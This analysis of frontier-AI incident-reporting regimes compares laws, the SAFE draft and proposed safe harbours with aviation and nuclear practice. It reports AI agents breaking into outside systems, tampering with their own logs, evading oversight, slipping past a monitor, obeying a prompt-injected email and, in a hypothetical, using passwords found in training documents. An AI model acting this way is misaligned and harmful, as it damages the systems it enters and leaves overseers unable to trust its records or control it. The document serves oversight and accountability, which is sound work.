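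A company that follows this guidance may create evidence against itself. Hoefer notes that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. National Law Review expects courts to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, although they are voluntary. It also notes that the guidance does not address legal privilege, and advises companies to consider having lawyers direct investigations, where appropriate, to preserve privilege. That is sensible advice for a client. But if lawyers then limit who can read the findings, as forensic investigators have described in cybersecurity, the government's request for openness could lead companies to write less down.

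SB 53 offers one way for federal guidance to become binding. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply with California's reporting rules by meeting a federal standard, which may come from a guidance document. The standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's rules and aim to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chose this option and then failed to meet the federal standard would violate California law. The October guidance could in principle serve as the standard, but the state would first have to designate it by regulation.

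Federal guidance is also likely to change. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST plans further work on sharing incident information and on dividing responsibilities between the companies that develop, deploy and use a model. It may also update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

### Bills in Congress

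Members of Congress have proposed several ways to turn requests to developers into legal duties. Merken and Scarcella describe one bill, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. The bill is closer to nuclear event reporting than SB 53 is, because even a failed attempt could be reportable. Another Senate proposal would give developers a duty of care and let the commerce secretary seek evidence that they were taking precautions. Officials would learn more about a company's safeguards, but this is different from requiring the company to report when a safeguard fails.

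Anthropic has also written a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that developers would have to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. The evaluators' duty improves on SB 53 because the company would no longer decide alone whether to report.

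But the draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, and it borrows language from California's. If Congress also copied California's definition of an incident, the gap that may have excluded the Hugging Face intrusion would apply nationwide, and states could find it harder to close. With a single federal rule, developers would not have to send similar reports to several states. Whether the public would benefit depends on which incidents must be reported, and developers have an interest in how Congress defines them.

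### Australia's planned law

Australia announced its own rules on 10 November 2026, after a government review of the OpenAI agent's intrusion into a health website with a Medicare statistics portal. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. One recommendation was to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of cyber incidents caused by agents and of misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend. If the legislation follows this recommendation, Australia could require reports about events that SB 53 leaves out.

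Australia's announced plan would require frontier AI companies operating there to notify the government of incidents "rapidly", allow independent evaluation of their models, and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The plan is not yet law, and the government has not published a draft bill or a starting date. It also has not decided which companies the plan would cover, what would count as an incident, how many hours or days "rapidly" means, or how large the penalties would be.

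The Australian government has also not decided how far to protect companies that report. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended expanding Australia's "limited use" protections, a form of safe harbour that restricts how the government can use information a company volunteers about an incident in later enforcement action. The November announcement did not mention expanding these protections, but the government accepted the review's recommendation to explore similar ones for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities.

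The review also recommended considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct. Such changes could discourage the reports that limited-use protection is meant to encourage, unless the offences covered concealment and reckless conduct, and the protection covered companies that reported promptly. A company that found an intrusion into a government website would then risk more by waiting several weeks than by calling the government the same day.

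## Designing a reporting system for frontier AI

Australia has not yet decided which AI incidents companies must report, or how far to protect the companies that report them. Anyone designing a reporting system has to settle both questions and decide who receives the reports, who investigates and what the public learns. The designs researchers and companies have proposed since 2024 differ most over near misses and legal protection.

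### Proposals since 2024

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers share different information with different audiences. Governments would learn how developers train their models and what they are training next, while other developers and independent experts would learn only about risks, harms and safeguards. An incident report sent to a competitor would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's design, training methods and data.

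This protects trade secrets, but it can also prevent other developers from learning from the incident. OpenAI found that training had rewarded its agents for tampering with their surroundings, and a rival that trains its models in a similar way would need to know that. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the information they would keep for governments overlaps with the information they would share.

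Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists six companies that have taken part so far: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to access or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations.

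Outsiders know little about how companies have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no examples and does not count the exchanges. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also found the details of the agreement's use unclear. In July 2026, Anthropic began searching its test records only after OpenAI's public statement, even though both companies belonged to the exchange. OpenAI could hardly have used the agreement to warn Anthropic sooner, because its own leaders did not understand what its agents were doing.

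The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would have much more specific rules. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others drafted it for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, and Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft to public comment on 4 August. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three events that members would have to report:

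- an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- it breaches confidential information;
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would keep the agent's instructions, the record of its actions and tool use, and details of the identities, permissions and credentials it used.

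| Deadline in the SAFE draft | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. If SAFE's other deadlines had run from that day, OpenAI would have had to file a confidential report by 24 July, publish an account by 19 August and give an update on repairs by 18 October. It published a first statement on 21 July and its technical report on 26 August, so the deadlines would have changed little. They would have mattered more to Services Australia, which waited at least two weeks to hear from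 OpenAI.

According to the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." This avoids the problem with California's SB 53, under which a developer may have to decide whether its model was deceptive. The rule would also have applied when Anthropic's models broke into real systems they took for simulations. However, it might not have covered Claude's false murder tip, because sending a message through a public website is not obviously unauthorised access.

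SAFE may never collect the most important reports, because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused most of the incidents disclosed in 2026, were not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance in August. Victims such as Hugging Face could still report incidents. In September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote for the AI governance think tank GovAI in September 2026, recommends changing the law. By then, California officials had said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold, a question that Arnold and Llerena had left open in July. OpenAI did notify European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers. The paper makes seven recommendations, and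 the events of 2026 illustrate the purpose of each.

| GovAI's recommendation | Relevant experience |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Staff at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never released |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | OpenAI set or negotiated the terms of the outside inquiry |
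| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators found gaps and false entries in the transcripts |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A candid report can help people who sue or prosecute the company |
| Require plans to fix failures, check the fixes and share the lessons | OpenAI's action plan does not provide for an outside check |

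The four designs make different choices on the main points:

| | Kolt and colleagues | Forum agreement | SAFE draft | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary at first, possibly law later | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law |
| Recipients | Governments, other developers, experts | Other members | SAFE and those affected | Authorities, with lessons for the industry |
| Near misses | Included | Members may share them | Some | Mandatory |
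| Protection for companies | Anonymity towards rivals; a legal safe harbour | Limits on how recipients use the information | Confidentiality, but no safe harbour | Trial safe harbours |
| Status | Academic proposal | In use | Draft | Recommendations |

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies should generally share near misses voluntarily, because a broad legal duty would overwhelm officials with reports. Its members have an interest in a narrow duty, but the concern is reasonable, since models often try to cheat in tests. American aviation avoids this problem with a short list of reportable events, which includes some near misses. A list for AI could include an agent trying to use credentials that nobody gave it, or tampering with its own log. Staff can recognise either without judging what the model intended. Arnold and Llerena would let a regulator revise the scope over time, since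 some events will become less informative once people understand them.

### What carries over from aviation and nuclear power

European airlines report the basic facts of an occurrence within days and their analysis months later. This staged approach suits AI well. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if the company is expected to have found the cause by then. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company file a simple notice when full reporting would interfere with its response, then a thorough report once it has resolved the event.

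Aviation's protection for individual reporters carries over less well to AI, because companies hold most of the evidence. A pilot can report from memory what she heard and did. Nobody at Anthropic saw Claude send the false murder tip, so no employee could have reported it until the company searched its records. A confidential channel for staff would still be useful for cases like OpenAI's in May and June, when employees saw warnings that their leaders did not see.

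Nuclear operators share their failures through INPO partly to protect a common reputation. AI developers have some of the same interest, since OpenAI's incident led governments to ask questions of the whole industry. But they also compete with each other, and a company that stops training to investigate may fall behind one that continues. Kolt and colleagues expected developers to hold back unless their competitors took the same risks.

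One proposal is reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. Developers could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Both measures would give companies a reason to contribute, although somebody would have to judge their good faith. Reciprocity is a poor rule for urgent warnings, because a company that has contributed nothing can still cause an accident that harms everyone.

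Lessons from AI incidents may also help attackers. An airline can safely disclose that two charts disagree, but an account of how an agent got past a monitor could help someone else's agent do the same. People who operate similar monitors should therefore hear about the weakness first, and the public report can identify it without explaining how to exploit it. Once operators have fixed the weakness, there is much less reason to withhold the details.

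Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told Infosecurity Magazine that agent failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy" (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). A developer may also replace a model before anyone has finished investigating it, so a lesson about one version will soon be out of date. The lesson will last longer if it describes the conditions that produced the behaviour, such as giving agents impossible tasks and a place to leave messages for one another. The developer then has to test its next model under the same conditions.

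Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machine, where no developer monitors it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a demonstration in June in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. If someone released such a worm, no frontier developer would have its logs, so victims and security researchers would have to report it.

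In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) introduced FLARE-AI, which lets anyone describe a flaw or incident once and is meant to send the report to everyone who needs it. They released it in July as a demonstration, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

### Removing the company's name

When a pilot's name is removed from a report, thousands of pilots could still have written it. If an exchange for five frontier developers removed the company's name from a report, readers would have only five candidates, and every useful detail would shorten the list.

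| What the report reveals | Developers it could describe |
|---|---|
| A frontier developer had an incident | 5 |
| Its agents worked for several days without a break | 3 |
| The model was an unreleased research prototype | 2 |
| The agents left messages in software meant for storing code packages | 1 |

The last detail may also be the one that other developers most need, because they can use it to decide where to look. Each yes-or-no detail that applies to half the remaining candidates halves the list. It takes nineteen such details to identify one person among 500,000, but three can be enough for one company among five. Rivals will often need fewer, because they hire each other's staff and know roughly how each company tests its models.

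Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that readers might infer a developer's identity from the evaluations it had run. They would therefore withhold the developer's name mainly from other developers and experts, and disclose it to trusted officials. An exchange can also protect a developer's identity by waiting a few months before circulating a report, or by combining several incidents into one lesson. But waiting leaves other companies exposed for longer, and combining works only if there are several similar incidents. Reports of a new kind of failure, which other developers know least about, would therefore get the weakest protection.

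Nuclear power suggests a different solution. American operators tolerate public event reports that name them because the law requires these reports from every operator. Designers of an AI reporting system could likewise accept that readers will recognise the company, and protect it by restricting how they may use the report.

### Agent logs as flight recorders

In an interview with Axios, Nvidia vice-president Justin Boitano compared an agent's harness to an aircraft's flight recorder. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, so it can record everything the agent does. This log can be much more detailed than a flight recorder's data, because it can include the agent's written reasoning and every message it received.

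Investigators need a record of the messages an AI agent received as well as the actions it took. In an example from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), testers sent an email with hidden instructions that led a Microsoft agent to reveal sensitive information. If the log had recorded the agent's actions but not the email, the agent would have seemed to be acting on its own. That would have pointed investigators towards the model's training instead of its defences against hostile messages.

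The comparison fails if the agent can change the log, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs. One common method gives every entry a short fingerprint, computed from its contents and the fingerprint before it. If someone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The developer can send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every hour, so nobody can recalculate the whole chain without being detected.

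Fingerprints show whether an entry was changed later, but not whether it was false from the start. The recorder therefore has to observe the computer directly, from a place the agent cannot access.

AI investigators can rerun an incident under different conditions if they have the model weights and test environments, which gives them a large advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot repeat an accident flight. METR and Redwood's researchers could not do this. The federal guidance also asks developers to preserve weights and test environments as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

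### Candour and impunity

The argument for a safe harbour is that, without one, companies will write less down because a candid report could help people who sue or prosecute them. Lawyers already encourage companies to do this in cybersecurity.

The argument against a safe harbour is that it lets companies impose risks on other people and then escape the consequences by confessing. A pilot who breaks a rule also endangers herself, but when OpenAI ran tests with safeguards turned off, Hugging Face suffered the intrusion. Justin Flores, a reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, doubted that lawmakers or voters would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get. He added that controllers can see aircraft on radar without a report, whereas an AI overseer who relies on voluntary reports has no independent way to see what companies are doing.

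Limited evidence suggests that developers do not need a safe harbour to disclose incidents. Several disclosed incidents without one in 2026, though after Hugging Face had exposed the first case. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE had met "very little pushback" despite offering no formal protection, but the companies willing to join a draft scheme are not necessarily those with the most to hide.

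The disclosure model helps distinguish the kinds of protection. Suppose a developer that disclosed an incident would pay a $20 million fine and $30 million in compensation, and lose $10 million of business. If it hid the incident and somebody exposed it, it would lose $100 million in total.

| Rule | Cost of disclosing | Cost if exposed | Disclosure pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
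| No protection | $60 million | $100 million | 60% |
| No fine for those who disclose | $40 million | $100 million | 40% |
| No fine, and victims cannot claim compensation | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |
| No fine, victims can claim, and an extra $100 million penalty for concealment | $40 million | $200 million | 20% |

Barring victims' claims encourages disclosure most, but victims lose the $30 million they would have received. Waiving the fine and punishing concealment heavily encourages almost as much disclosure while preserving their claims. This approach still depends on someone discovering what the company hid, which is another reason to require logs and outside inspections.

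A safe harbour can therefore cover some things and exclude others:

| Protection from | Could cover | Should exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Fines for an honest mistake that the company reports promptly and repairs | Recklessness, falsified records, concealment, and carrying on after a clear warning |
| Use in court | The report itself and the company's analysis of the causes | Logs and other facts, and victims' right to compensation |
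| Publication | Unrepaired flaws, employees' names and details useful mainly to competitors | Notice to those affected, and the safety lesson |

The hardest exclusion from penalty protection to apply is the one for continuing after a warning. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after tracing suspicious activity to its agents. If they misread an ambiguous alert, punishing the company may discourage the next report, but if managers had made stopping a test difficult or costly, leniency would reward a bad policy. An outsider has to decide which happened, and can do so only after seeing the evidence, so protection should be provisional until the inquiry ends.

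The American government may be moving towards leniency. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, so the claim needs better confirmation. Even if it is true, federal leniency would not bind state attorneys general or victims who sue.

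### Who should receive the reports

A regulator can demand missing evidence and order a company to stop a dangerous test. It can also fine the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to vet every sentence the company sends the regulator. MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, wants the government to be the "cop on the beat" and to have a "candid and comprehensive" exchange with companies. In aviation, the United States gave policing and candid exchange to different agencies.

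AI has no exact counterpart to NASA. NIST comes closest in the United States, because it develops standards and does not police AI companies. It now accepts voluntary reports, but so does the NSA, an intelligence agency with much less experience of publishing what it learns. A neutral body would also share NASA's main weakness of having to persuade others to fix the problems it finds.

An industry group probably has the most technical expertise, and it can act quickly. But if it also decides what counts as an incident, companies will write the definitions that outsiders use to judge them. SAFE's draft would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues in CircleID that the draft lacks a public institution like NASA. He wants international bodies such as the OECD to help define incidents and distribute lessons,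 without seeing confidential reports. He would publish lessons by default. A company could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but it would not make the final decision on whether publication is safe.

Kolt and colleagues proposed that a government body receiving incident reports should be able to keep secrets, understand the reports, act on them and stay independent. These four tests suit any recipient, but few bodies would pass them all, so it makes sense to split the information. The regulator would receive a short factual notice, a neutral body would receive the full analysis, and other developers would receive technical warnings.

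If reports are split between a regulator and a private industry channel, a company could hide a serious incident from the regulator by reporting it only in the private channel. The Frontier Model Forum, however, is concerned that companies will share less with one another if sharing triggers a duty to report. The compromise that the NRC reached with INPO could address both concerns. Officials would read the private reports to check for unreported incidents, but could not base enforcement on them.

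### A near miss from alert to repair

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 an agent in a training run comes across working passwords for a company that books hospital appointments. Someone had left them in the training documents by mistake. The agent tries to log in to the booking system, although nobody told it to. The attempt sets off an alert and fails, but only because engineers had switched off the internet connection that afternoon for maintenance. Otherwise, a faulty setting would have let the agent through.

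The developer's staff stop the run, preserve the logs and call the booking company the same day. They don't yet know why the agent tried to log in, but the booking company can change its passwords without knowing that.

By Friday 11 December, the developer sends a confidential report to a neutral body. It gives the times, the agent's task, what the agent tried to do and what stopped it. The regulator receives a much shorter notice. Analysts at the neutral body find that two other developers have reported agents trying passwords they came across. Without the pooled reports, each company might have treated its own case as an oddity.

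Three similar cases, one of which could have disrupted hospitals, meet the threshold for an independent inquiry. The investigators choose their own questions, interview staff and rerun the model in isolation. They find that training had rewarded agents for using any password that worked. They also find that a manager had postponed a check of the network settings to save time, which they could not have learned from the log alone.

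The neutral body publishes a first lesson on 6 January, before the inquiry has finished. It advises developers to search training documents for working passwords and to check what their agents do when they find one. It leaves out the booking company's name and the details of the faulty setting. By 7 March the developer has corrected the setting and changed the training. An outside tester then plants dummy passwords to see whether the next model tries them.

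In December 2026, parts of this system exist:

| Step | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notice to those affected | Federal guidance asks developers to warn the owners of compromised systems, but an unsuccessful attempt may not count |
| Confidential report | NIST and the NSA accept voluntary reports of near misses; California would not require one here; SAFE was still a draft in September |
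| Independent inquiry | Only if the developer invites one |
| Public lesson | Developers can publish their own, and federal guidance encourages it; no public body does for AI what NASA's newsletter does for aviation |
| Checked repair | Developers can hire testers, but no American law requires an outsider to check this repair |

Outside checks may soon become more common. In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes internal controls and external auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from 4 December, says they have promised to hire the auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee that will assess compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027. The auditors could test the developer's repair if their contracts allow it, but the hospital booking company would have no right to see the result.
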